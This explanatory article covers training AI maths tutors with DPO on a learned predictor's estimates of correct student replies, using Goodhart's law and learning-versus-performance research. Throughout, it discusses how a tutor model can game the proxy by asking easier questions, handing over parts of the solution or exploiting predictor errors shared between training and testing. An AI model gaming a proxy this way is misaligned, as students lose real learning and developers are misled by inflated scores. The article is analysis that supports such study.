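# Training AI tutors on predicted student answers: how optimising a learned proxy can miss real learning

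## Tutors, predictors of student answers, and Goodhart's law

A language-model tutor is a program that teaches by written conversation. It runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. The program gives the model the problem, the student's work so far and instructions on how to teach, and the model writes the tutor's next message. Khan Academy's Khanmigo works this way and reaches millions of students. Tutoring software is much older than language models. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the makers of early systems such as AutoTutor had to write every teaching strategy and feedback rule by hand. Developers can now make a fluent tutor with little more than a prompt.

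A language model trained to be right tends to give the whole solution, which students may not learn from, whereas a good tutor often holds it back and asks a guiding question. Developers have mostly dealt with this by training or prompting their models to imitate good teaching by finding the student's mistake, offering a hint and withholding the answer. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a tutor could follow such principles and still help the student much less than it might, because nothing in its training depends on how the student does. They trained their tutor model (the language model that writes the tutor's messages) to prefer messages after which a student's next answer would probably be correct. The training also used a rubric score, a grade against written teaching criteria, to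 preserve the older principles.

No student took part. A second model, the outcome predictor, estimated how likely a correct answer was.

### Why real outcomes are scarce

The obvious alternative is to try the messages on students and count the right answers, but such a trial yields little for the time and effort it takes. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google & Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone that enrolled 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms and ran for eight weeks. It found a gain of 0.258 standard deviations for classes that used Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which is useful but is only one comparison for one version of one product. A longer trial doesn't necessarily help much. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed Khanmigo in schools for two years and found that the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised.

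Training a tutor this way requires thousands of comparisons between messages. Scarlatos and colleagues generated up to four candidate messages for the same point in a dialogue and wanted to know which would work best. They couldn't test them all on one real student, because hearing one message would affect how the student responded to the next. A fair comparison would take many similar students stuck at similar points, and Scarlatos and colleagues wrote that access to enough students was "beyond our capability". *TeachLM* (2025), a paper on training tutors with data from real learners, also raises an ethical objection to testing candidate tutors on students, which is that some students would get the bad tutors.

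Of 88 tutoring studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 77 graded the quality of the teaching, 10 measured learning in people, and one tested whether the learning transferred or lasted. Many of the 88 never set out to show learning, so these are not failure rates. In a November 2026 evidence review for Stanford's AI Hub for Education, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found 52 papers with strong causal evidence, while the field's repository held 1,686. They could not yet say whether AI tools produce long-term gains.

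### The working vocabulary

A dialogue from Scarlatos and colleagues illustrates most of the terms. A student is working on a problem in which Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half dozen. The student calculates that each dozen sells for $60 and calls that the profit. The human tutor points out that the strawberries cost Chloe something and tells the student to try again. The trained tutor model instead asks what half of $50 is. The outcome predictor estimates the chance of a correct reply at 0.33 after the human's message and 0.84 after the model's.

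Numbers like these come from knowledge tracing, which uses a student's past answers to estimate what they have mastered and so predict their next answer. The unit of mastery is the knowledge component, a single skill or fact that a question requires. LearnLab's *Knowledge component* entry gives the example of vertical angles being congruent. A student may be able to state this rule, or may simply act as if it were true. Nobody can observe mastery directly, so it has to be estimated from answers.

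In a simple example with invented figures, there is a 0.5 chance that a pupil can convert dozens to half dozens. Pupils who can do it answer such questions correctly nine times in ten, while those who can't still guess right two times in ten. Before any evidence, the predicted chance of a correct answer is therefore 0.55. If the pupil gets one right, Bayes' rule raises the estimated chance of mastery from 0.5 to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82, and the predicted chance of getting the next one right rises to about 0.77. Practical systems also allow for the pupil learning between questions.

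A conversation has no set list of test items, so *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues Using LLMs* (Scarlatos, Baker and Lan, 2025) treats each tutor question and the student's reply as a very small test. It uses the Common Core standards for American school mathematics as the knowledge components. Its predictor, LLMKT, is a language model that takes the dialogue up to and including the tutor's latest message and estimates the probability that the student's reply will be correct. The 0.33 and the 0.84 come from LLMKT.

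A student simulator goes further and writes the student's reply. Asked for half of $50, it might write "25", or "I don't get what that has to do with the profit". In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) say a simulator should make the mistakes its particular student makes and change its answer when a tutor gives it guidance. Conventional knowledge tracing can't do the second because it has no way to take in an explanation. Researchers use these terms loosely. For example, Scarlatos and colleagues call LLMKT a student simulator, although it only gives a probability.

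Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples, which adjusts its internal weights so that its output becomes more like them. A tutor model fine-tuned on a few thousand messages that end in a question will start ending its own messages that way. A preference pair is a training example made up of two candidate replies for the same point in a dialogue, with one marked as better. The two strawberry replies would form such a pair, with the question about half of $50 as the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the training method in the main case, shifts the tutor model's probabilities towards the better reply in each pair and away from the worse one.

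DPO measures that shift against a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the tutor model as it stood before this stage of training. The copy acts as an anchor. Without one, the tutor model could wander off into messages that score well and no longer resemble tutoring. The usual measure of how far it has wandered is the KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_t \pi(t)\,\log\frac{\pi(t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t)},$$

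where $\pi(t)$ is the probability that the trained model writes message $t$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t)$ is the reference model's probability for the same message. Say there are only two possible messages, a question and a hint, and the reference model writes each half the time. If the trained model also splits them evenly, the divergence is zero. If it writes the question 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), about 0.37 with natural logarithms. It would also be 0.37 if the model wrote the hint 90% of the time. KL divergence registers how far a model has moved and is blind to whether the move did any good.

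### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The predicted chance of a correct answer is a proxy, a measurable quantity that training raises in place of the true goal. Here the true goal is lasting learning that the student can use without the tutor. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The psychologist Donald Campbell made much the same point about schools in 1976. He thought achievement tests were much less informative about a school that teaches for the scores than about one that teaches normally.

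Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe a regulator who has a true goal G but can see only a metric M, and who therefore favours whatever scores high on M. They show that this can go wrong through four different mechanisms, all of which are called Goodhart's law.

In the regressional variant, selecting on an imperfect metric also selects for its errors. For example, if a teacher gives a prize to the top scorer on a short quiz, the winner is probably both able and lucky, and will tend to do worse on the next quiz. In the simplest model, M is G plus random noise. If ability and luck vary equally across the class, a pupil who scores three points above the average is, on average, only one and a half points above it in ability. The top scorer is still the best choice, but their score tends to overstate their ability.

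The extremal variant appears when selection reaches values so unusual that the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. Among ordinary pupils, faster readers tend to understand more, but a pupil who gets through 900 words a minute is very likely skimming. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, likens the difference between these two variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Someone who knows how noisy a quiz is can discount the top score, but data from ordinary readers give little indication that the link between speed and understanding breaks down at extreme speeds.

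Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a metric in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which teaches them nothing. Similarly, in many classes the better essays are also longer because pupils who know more have more to say, but requiring everyone to write another page adds length without adding knowledge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem in language models, where a learned scorer learns to use answer length as a sign of quality, and training against it produces longer answers that are no better.

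In adversarial Goodhart, someone exploits a metric that was chosen by another person with different aims. For example, if a school pays teachers by their pupils' test results, a teacher may alter the answer sheets. This looks just like the altered grade in the causal case, except that the school chose the metric and the teacher did the altering. Students can also exploit a metric. A student who wants to be finished with the homework may press an AI tutor until it gives up the answer, and the student's next reply will then be correct.

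### A wrong prediction and a wrong target

None of this shows where a particular proxy will fail. A tutor trained on predicted answers has two weak points, which are easy to confuse because both can lead to a high score even though the student hasn't learned.

The prediction can be wrong, as when the predictor gives the strawberry question 0.84 and the student, thrown by the change of subject, writes "I don't know". The target can also be wrong, even when the prediction is good. Suppose the predictor gives 0.84 and the student writes "25". The student has only halved fifty, and the correct answer doesn't show whether that helped. The student may still believe that the profit is $60 a dozen, or the small step may have been exactly what they needed, since working out the cost is part of working out the profit.

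In symbols, let $\hat p(t)$ be the predicted chance of a correct reply to message $t$, let $p(t)$ be the real chance, and let $\ell(t)$ be the learning that the message produces, on some scale that allows a comparison. Then

$$\hat p(t) - \ell(t) = \big[\hat p(t) - p(t)\big] + \big[p(t) - \ell(t)\big].$$

The first bracket is the prediction error, and the second is the error in the target. This assumes a common scale, which nobody has. Either bracket can be negative. A hard question may teach a student a lot even though the student is unlikely to answer it correctly, and training on next answers will then push the tutor away from asking it.

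Variants of Goodhart's law can arise both between the predicted and real chance of a correct student answer and between that real chance and learning. In the regressional variant, for example, the candidate tutor response with the highest predicted chance is disproportionately likely to be one that the predictor has overrated. Even if the predictor were flawless, the response with the highest real chance would be disproportionately likely to ask for something easy.

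More and better records of real students should shrink the first bracket but will not shrink the second. A more accurate predictor could even enlarge the second bracket by steering the tutor more efficiently towards questions that students can already answer.

A large school trial gives some idea of how the second fault might look when no predictor is involved. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee to use maths practice software with or without an AI tutor. After a mistake, students with the tutor were more likely to get their next attempt right. These were students' actual answers, not predictions, so the first bracket is zero. The difference was much harder to see on a test a week later. The clearest gain was about three percentage points, on the question that matched the first exercise,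 and only among students who had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. This gain was marginally significant and roughly as large as the gain from practising the topic at all. There was essentially no difference on the matching question from the topic they hadn't practised. Students with the tutor also worked more slowly and answered fewer questions, so some of the gap between the next attempt and the later test may come from less practice rather than the wrong kind of help.

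## How a tutor is trained on predicted student answers

The Tennessee trial had real student answers to count, but Scarlatos and colleagues, who published their method at the 2025 International Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Education, had only written dialogues. They scored candidate tutor messages for points in those dialogues and trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on the resulting preference pairs. They preferred a small model because large commercial ones can be expensive and can take private student data out of the developer's control.

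Part of this method comes from earlier work. In *Improving the Validity of Automatically Generated Feedback via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Scarlatos, Smith and colleagues had GPT-4 grade short feedback messages on wrong answers to maths questions, built preference pairs from the grades, and trained a model on them with DPO. The grades did not depend on what a student would do next. The 2025 method adds an outcome predictor to take that into account.

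### The dialogues and the candidates

The dialogues come from *MathDial* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2023), a public dataset built from grade-school word problems. The researchers had ChatGPT attempt each problem 50 times and kept a solution with the most common wrong answer. They then hired 91 people with teaching experience through Prolific, a website for recruiting paid study participants, to play the tutor. A GPT-3.5 model played the student, using the wrong solution and one of six profiles of typical difficulties with algebra. The tutor could see the correct solution and had to choose a type of teaching move before writing each message. The tutors themselves judged that almost 89% of the conversations cleared up the student's confusion.

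The tutors thought most of the simulated mistakes were typical of a sixth grader. This is some evidence that the simulated students make realistic mistakes, but weaker evidence that they respond realistically to help. The outcome predictor, LLMKT, learned from the same dialogues, so the "student answers" it predicts are a language model's answers. Scarlatos and colleagues call MathDial "half-authentic" and used it because they knew of no larger public set of one-to-one maths tutoring dialogues.

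They set aside 588 dialogues for testing. To save on grading costs, they trained on only part of the rest, 483 dialogues containing 3,080 tutor turns, and used another 135 to check progress. Each of these turns had four candidate messages. One was the human tutor's original. GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, wrote another from a prompt that included the rubric and told it to aim for a correct reply. Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B each wrote one from a general instruction to act as a maths tutor.

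The 3B model was included mostly to supply weak candidate messages for the preference pairs. The human tutors' messages tended to score poorly on the rubric, but in many cases they had a higher predicted chance of getting a correct reply than GPT-4o's. Scarlatos and colleagues attribute this to the human tutors' concision.

### From two scores to a preference pair

LLMKT supplies the first score, the probability $y$ that the student's next reply will be correct. GPT-4o supplies the second by grading the message against the rubric. It answers six yes-or-no questions: whether the message is accurate, moves the student forward, identifies the mistake, gives a useful hint, withholds the final answer and encourages the student. It then gives an overall grade from 1 to 10. The prompt also shows GPT-4o what the human tutor wrote, mainly to help it judge accuracy. Only the overall grade goes into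 training, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With $r$ for the rescaled grade, a candidate's combined score is

$$s = \lambda y + (1-\lambda) r.$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the predicted answer counts relative to the rubric, from 0 (only the rubric) to 1 (only the prediction), with a default of 0.5. Scarlatos and colleagues included the rubric partly to discourage the tutor from oversimplifying.

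The rubric can only do this by outweighing the prediction, because in a weighted sum a high $y$ makes up for a low $r$. The 2024 feedback study used a stricter formula, which gave zero to any message with a false statement, however good it was otherwise. Here a false statement only lowers the overall grade GPT-4o gives the message, and a high enough $y$ can offset that.

Two candidates form a preference pair only if their combined scores differ by more than 0.1. Suppose GPT-4o gives both candidates $r = 0.9$, and LLMKT gives one $y = 0.60$ and the other $y = 0.45$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, their combined scores are 0.75 and 0.675, a difference of 0.075, so they form no pair and the tutor model learns nothing from the comparison. At $\lambda = 1$, the difference is 0.15, so they form a pair. Two messages with equal rubric grades therefore need predictions more than 0.2 apart at the default $\lambda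 = 0.5$, but only more than 0.1 apart at $\lambda = 1$, where the rubric has no weight.

So $\lambda$ affects which comparisons exist as well as which message wins them. Take an easy question with $y = 0.80$ and $r = 0.50$, and a fuller hint with $y = 0.50$ and $r = 0.90$ (invented figures):

| $\lambda$ | Easy question | Fuller hint | Training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.900 | hint preferred |
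| 0.25 | 0.575 | 0.800 | hint preferred |
| 0.5 | 0.650 | 0.700 | none |
| 0.75 | 0.725 | 0.600 | question preferred |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.500 | question preferred |

At the default setting, a sharp disagreement between the two scores can cancel out and leave no trace in the training data.

A low threshold would keep pairs whose score difference may be noise, but a high one would discard too much data. Four candidates per turn form six pairs, so 3,080 turns could have given 18,480 pairs. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a threshold of 0.1, Scarlatos and colleagues kept 9,662, or about half. Each pair records only which message scored higher, so a win by 0.11 counts the same in training as a win by 0.60.

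### Distillation and the DPO loss

The first of two training stages is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Scarlatos and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on GPT-4o's candidate messages in three passes. The resulting model already did well on the rubric, and they could run it themselves. They started DPO from this model and used a frozen copy of it as the reference model. Using the original Llama model instead worked much less well.

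DPO comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, who were looking for a simpler way to train on human preferences. The usual way was to fit a reward model to people's choices between answers, then use reinforcement learning to find a language model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R(x,t)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $R(x,t)$ is the reward for message $t$ in dialogue $x$. The number $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the reference model. This problem has an exact solution:

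$$\pi^*(t\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,t)/\beta\big).$$

The best model takes the reference model's probability for each message and scales it up or down according to the message's reward. In the earlier example, the reference model writes a question half the time and a hint half the time. If the question's reward is 0.15 higher than the hint's, the best model writes the question 57% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ and 82% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$.

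Rafailov and colleagues then ran the formula backwards. If a model's probabilities follow from the rewards, the rewards can be read off from the probabilities:

$$R(x,t) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(t\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t\mid x)} + c(x).$$

The term $c(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, but it is the same for every message at the same point in a dialogue, so it cancels when one message's reward is subtracted from another's. A standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, needs only that difference to give the probability that one message beats another. The separate reward model and the reinforcement learning both drop out, and what remains is a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

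$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(t^w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t^w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(t^l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t^l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $x$ is the tutor model's full input, including its instructions and the dialogue so far. The winning message is $t^w$ and the losing one is $t^l$. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is its adjustable weights.

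The first fraction is the probability that the model in training writes the winning message, divided by the probability that the reference model does. Its logarithm is zero if the two probabilities are equal and positive if training has made the message more likely. The second fraction is the same ratio for the losing message. Subtracting the second logarithm from the first gives the shift towards the winner, which $\beta$ scales. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, with $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. The negative logarithm of that value is a penalty that shrinks towards zero as the value approaches 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages the penalty over all the pairs.

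When DPO begins, the tutor model and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the penalty is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69, for every pair. If training then makes a winning message twice as likely and the losing message half as likely, the difference between the logarithms is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Multiplying by $\beta = 0.1$ gives 0.139, $\sigma$ of that is about 0.53, and the penalty falls only to 0.63.

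The loss depends only on the difference between the two messages, so it also falls if both become less likely and the loser drops faster. It never quite reaches zero, and moving the model further always lowers it a little, so the length of training matters as well as $\beta$.

The worse the model's current ordering of a pair, the larger the adjustment. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the probability of winning messages and lowering that of losing ones without this weighting. On a summarisation task, the resulting model wrote the word "when" over and over.

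In the original DPO method, people choose the winner of each pair. Scarlatos and colleagues used the combined score instead and left the loss unchanged. The loss doesn't account for errors in that score, so a pair in which LLMKT overrated the winner affects the tutor model as much as a pair in which it was right.

### Why the anchor was loose

Scarlatos and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, which they describe as low next to a common value of 0.5. It is lower than the 0.5 they used in the 2024 feedback study, but it isn't low for DPO in general, since Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 only for summarisation.

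They chose a low $\beta$ because they found that the tutor model had to move further from the distilled model before LLMKT's predictions would go up. The arithmetic above shows how a low $\beta$ produces that movement. At $\beta = 0.5$, doubling the winner's probability and halving the loser's would have reduced the penalty to 0.41, compared with 0.63 at the lower $\beta$, leaving much less to gain from moving further.

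A looser anchor also makes it easier for the model to move too far from where it started. Rafailov and colleagues explain that such a model can leave the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, or collapse into a single high-scoring answer. Scarlatos and colleagues report no KL divergence for this tutor, so we can't tell how far it moved, but its training was short. They went through the pairs once in batches of 64, or about 150 updates, and the loss on the validation pairs was lowest after that pass. But the same two models had scored the validation pairs, so this check could not have revealed an error that the predictor made consistently.

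LLMKT and GPT-4o scored all the training messages before DPO began. These messages came from human tutors, GPT-4o and the two Llama models. Neither scorer rated the tutor model's own messages as they changed during training, and the predictor first scored the trained tutor's messages in the final test. Yang and colleagues instead trained a chess tutor by reinforcement learning, with a student simulator supplying the reward for what the tutor wrote.

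### What rose, and what measured it

On the test dialogues, the predicted chance of a correct reply rose from 0.47 after distillation to 0.65 after DPO. The figures below are all averages of model-generated scores.

| Source of the messages | Predicted chance of a correct reply | Rubric score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 0.45 | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 9.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted only | 0.43 | 7.20 |
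| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on human tutors' messages | 0.47 | 4.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, distilled from GPT-4o | 0.47 | 8.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, distilled and then trained with DPO | 0.65 | 9.37 |

Even with a prompt to aim for a correct student reply, GPT-4o reached a predicted chance of only 0.49. Training on comparisons raised the prediction much further than prompting did. The DPO-trained tutor scored 16 percentage points higher than GPT-4o, or 33% in relative terms, with almost no loss on the rubric. Scarlatos and colleagues read the messages and concluded that the tutor had done this mainly by setting more concrete and manageable tasks, as in the strawberry problem.

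Only the human tutors' messages in the table have student replies on record. Scarlatos and colleagues report in their study of LLMKT that the simulated students got 49.86% of the labelled turns right across the whole dataset, which is reasonably close to the 0.45 that LLMKT predicted for the human messages in the test portion. The 0.65 cannot be checked this way, because no student, real or simulated, answered the models' messages.

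The rubric scores also need careful interpretation. Many of the human tutors' messages were short and just told the student to try again, and tutors occasionally got frustrated, but they were not working to this rubric. GPT-4o had the rubric in its prompt, wrote the messages for distillation, and graded all the messages, including its own. Scarlatos and colleagues acknowledge that it may have favoured its own writing. Because both leading scores are so close to the top of the scale, the 0.03 gap between them is very little evidence of a difference in quality.

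A bigger difficulty is that the same predictor, LLMKT, ranked the training pairs and scored the test set. The test dialogues were new to the tutor model, so it could not have memorised good messages for them, but an error in LLMKT could still affect both training and testing. Suppose LLMKT scores any message ending in a short question 0.1 too high. Such messages win more comparisons, so the tutor model learns to write them, and LLMKT overrates them again in the test. The average score rises, though the chance of a correct reply may not have changed.

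Adak and colleagues write that a judge or simulated learner used in training is "part of the method, not a neutral instrument". Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), who include three of the five researchers behind the tutor, later gave a similar warning about their own work in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*. They used the same score threshold and DPO to train student simulators, and cautioned that a model trained on scores from language models can learn to exploit errors in those scores. They recommended that human experts evaluate any system trained this way.

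So the 0.65 is strong evidence that the optimisation raised the quantity it was meant to raise, even on dialogues not used in training, but much weaker evidence about its effect on students. Scarlatos and colleagues name the lack of real students as the most significant limitation of their work. They call for tests with real students and for training on longer-term outcomes, such as mastery of a concept or results on a test after the dialogue.

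### Changing the weight on correctness

Scarlatos and colleagues also trained the tutor with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and compared the results on 500 turns. As the formula would suggest, increasing the weight on the predicted answer generally raised the predicted chance of a correct reply and lowered the rubric score. The researchers suggest a $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 0.75 for getting most of the gain in predicted correctness without losing much on the rubric.

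Raising the weight on predicted correctness from 0.75 to 1 gave no further gain in predicted correctness, even though nothing else then counted. Lowering the weight from 0.25 to 0 reduced the rubric score, even though the rubric then had all the weight. Scarlatos and colleagues take this to mean that including a little of either signal may help improve the other. This is plausible, because a message that pinpoints the mistake and gives a usable hint should make a correct reply more likely, and a message that a student can act on is often good teaching.

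A simpler possible explanation is the way the pairs were made. If the threshold stayed at 0.1 throughout, then at $\lambda = 1$ any two messages whose predictions differed by just over 0.1 would form a pair. At $\lambda = 0.75$, two messages with equal rubric grades would need a difference of more than 0.13. Moving from 0.75 to 1 would therefore add pairs with smaller predicted differences, which are more likely to be noise, and remove the rubric as a check on them. At $\lambda = 0$ the grades are whole numbers, so many candidates will tie, with no predictions to break the ties. Each setting trained the tutor on a different collection of pairs, so the sweep can't separate the effect of the weight from the effect of the collection. With only 500 turns behind each point, some of the unevenness may also be chance.

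## Why a correct next answer is not the same as learning

Suppose the outcome predictor were perfect and gave the true chance of a correct reply to any message. The trained tutor's 0.65 would then mean that students answered correctly 65% of the time. Training would still reward the tutor only for the student's next reply, which is several steps short of lasting learning.

### A ladder of outcomes

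The steps form a ladder, with the easiest outcome to measure at the top of this table and the true goal at the bottom.

| Outcome | In the strawberry problem | How it can happen without lasting learning |
|---|---|---|
| Next answer correct | The student answers the tutor's latest question | The question was easy, or the tutor had nearly given the answer |
| Same problem solved | With the tutor's help, the student reaches Chloe's total profit of $500 | The tutor did the hard steps |
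| New problem solved alone | Without the tutor, the student finds the profit on cakes bought by the tray and sold by the slice | The method is still fresh and soon fades |
| Skill kept weeks later | The student solves such a problem a month on, mixed in with problems of other kinds | Luck, or practice somewhere else |

The cake problem tests near transfer, because its solution has the same structure as the strawberry problem's. Pan and Bjork (2020) use "transfer" to mean applying knowledge across a range of situations rather than only those that match the lesson, and "retention" to mean keeping it over weeks, months or years. They want instruction to produce both.

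The outcomes are connected, since a student who can't answer any of the tutor's questions is unlikely to solve the problem, let alone a new one. But the later outcomes are much harder to use in training. A reply arrives within a minute and follows one message, whereas a test result a month later follows hundreds of messages, other lessons and some forgetting, so it is hard to tell which message helped. In 17 of the 88 tutoring studies that Adak and colleagues coded, the strongest evidence was about how the task or the conversation went, which corresponds to the upper half of the table.

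### What a perfect predictor would reward

Test designers often use a simple formula, the Rasch model, for the chance that a student answers a question correctly:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}.$$

Here $a$ is the student's ability and $d$ is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the student has an even chance of answering correctly. In an exam everyone gets the same questions, so $d$ is fixed and a higher score points to a higher $a$. In a tutoring dialogue the tutor chooses the question. It can raise the chance of a correct answer by teaching the student something, which raises $a$, or by asking something easier, which lowers $d$. The formula depends only on $a-d$, so the probability alone doesn't show which happened. The gap between 0.33 and 0.84 in the strawberry dialogue is a difference of about 2.4 in $a-d$, and one message seems unlikely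 to raise anyone's ability that much.

Splitting a problem into steps is the simplest way to lower $d$. Suppose a problem has four steps, and a student has a 0.8 chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The student's chance of getting the final answer right is $0.8^4$, or about 0.41, but if the tutor asks for one step at a time, the chance is 0.8 on every turn. The score almost doubles without any change in the student. Good tutors also split up problems for students who are stuck, but if the tutor never lets the student put the steps back together, the student doesn't practise deciding what to do next, which is often the hard part of a word problem.

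Revealing part of the solution has a similar effect. A tutor could say that half a dozen strawberries cost Chloe $25 and sell for $30, then ask for the difference. In the extreme case, called handover, the tutor gives the solution or leaves only a trivial step.

A tutor could also avoid new skills. With the guessing and error rates from the earlier knowledge-tracing example, a student with a 0.9 chance of having mastered a skill will answer a question on it correctly with probability 0.83. For a skill with a 0.3 chance of mastery, that probability is 0.41. Even with a perfect predictor, training would favour the question on the first skill, which the student needs to practise less.

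Finally, a tutor could avoid challenging the student. Once the student has found the profit, a useful next question might be what price would double it, or why the cost matters at all, but the student could easily get either one wrong. The tutor could instead ask "What is 10 times 50?", which the student will probably get right.

Scarlatos and colleagues chose between messages about one fixed maths problem, so their tutor had little chance to switch to a skill the student already had. It could still ask an easier question or give away part of the solution. Both make a correct reply more likely, but so does a clear explanation of the mistake, which really helps the student. Even a reward based on a perfect predictor would treat all three the same way.

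### Two readings of the strawberry dialogue

A math problem asks for Chloe's total profit on 50 dozen strawberries. The student first calculates the profit on a dozen as $50 minus $30. When the tutor asks how many half dozens are in each dozen, the student correctly answers two, but then mistakes the $60 of sales for profit. Scarlatos and colleagues compare three messages the tutor could send next.

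| Tutor | What the message supplies | What it asks for | Predicted chance of a correct reply | Rubric score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | $60 isn't the profit, because the strawberries cost something | Another try | 0.33 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | Half a dozen costs $25, so the profit on it is $5 | The total profit | 0.59 | 10 |
| Trained tutor | A plan to find the cost of half a dozen first | $50 divided by 2 | 0.84 | 10 |

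The trained tutor's question may be sound scaffolding, temporary support that lets a learner do something they can't yet do alone. Scarlatos and colleagues favour this reading. They point out that GPT-4o gives away half the solution and then asks for a multi-step calculation, whereas the trained tutor asks for one manageable step the student can build on. They also found that most of the trained tutor's tasks were nontrivial. In another dialogue, it asks how long a 200 GB download takes at 2 GB a minute, and the student has to work out what to do with the two numbers. They call the behaviour of setting such tasks "emergent" because it appeared to come from training on the predictor's scores.

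There is some evidence that adjusting difficulty to each student helps them learn. The Mack Institute's *Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung On More Effective Classroom AI* describes a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei, in which an algorithm adjusted the difficulty of each student's problems. These students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam than students who worked through a standard sequence from easy to hard. But adjusting difficulty ought to include setting harder problems when a student is ready for them, and training a tutor on the student's next answer does not reward it for doing that.

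The other reading is that the trained tutor has just asked an easier question. Someone who had never seen the problem could divide 50 by 2, because the tutor has already decided that the student should work in half dozens and that this means halving the price. The student may not have needed help with half dozens, having just said correctly that there are two in a dozen. The student had missed that profit means subtracting the cost, and needed only one subtraction, $60 minus $50, to get the answer for a dozen. The human tutor's message is curt, but it addresses that mistake.

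Scarlatos and colleagues acknowledge that some of the tasks are only simple arithmetic. Their word "emergent" fits either reading, because training would have reinforced whatever raised the prediction. The rubric doesn't help decide between the two readings. As grader, GPT-4o gave 10 out of 10 to both the trained tutor's message and its own, even though its own gives away half of the solution.

Two university students also compared the three tutors' messages at 50 points in ten dialogues, ranking them by how likely each was to get a correct reply. They gave the trained tutor the best mean rank, 1.75, against 2.12 for the human tutors and 2.13 for GPT-4o. They also gave it the highest rubric scores. However, they hardly agreed on the rankings. Their Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.06. The rankings also concerned only the student's next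 reply, not whether the student learned.

An easy check would be to replace the message's last sentence with "How much did she pay for half a dozen?" The student would then have to work out that this calls for halving the price. A steep fall in the chance of a correct reply would mean that much of the gain came from sparing the student that decision, while a small fall would mean that supplying the bare division had contributed little. Reading whole dialogues would also help. Scaffolding is supposed to be temporary, so the questions should cover more steps as the student improves, and the student should eventually do the subtraction without being told to.

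Neither check measures learning. To measure it, researchers would have to randomly assign students to different tutors for whole dialogues, then give everyone the same new problem to solve alone, and another some weeks later. If the trained tutor is scaffolding well, its students should do better on those problems. If it is mostly asking easier questions, its students should get more answers right during the dialogue but do no better afterwards. The score on a new problem could also replace the next answer as the training reward. Nobody has yet run this experiment on the trained tutor, but researchers have run roughly similar experiments on other kinds of teaching.

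### Learning and performance

Psychologists encountered this problem long before AI tutors existed. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) use "performance" for what an observer can measure during or immediately after practice, and "learning" for the relatively permanent changes that support retention and transfer. Their review covers decades of experiments in which one changed without the other, or the two changed in opposite directions.

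In an early example, published in 1930, Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group found no food at the end until day 11, and until then made about as many errors as rats that never found any. Once the food appeared, the group's errors quickly dropped to about the level of rats that had been fed all along, which suggests that they had been learning the maze before their performance showed it.

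Practice can also help after performance has stopped improving. In 1929 Krueger had two groups study lists of words until they could recall every one, and one group then kept studying for as long again. That group remembered more on tests up to 28 days later. This counts slightly in favour of a tutor that asks easy questions, since students aren't necessarily wasting time when they practise what they can already do.

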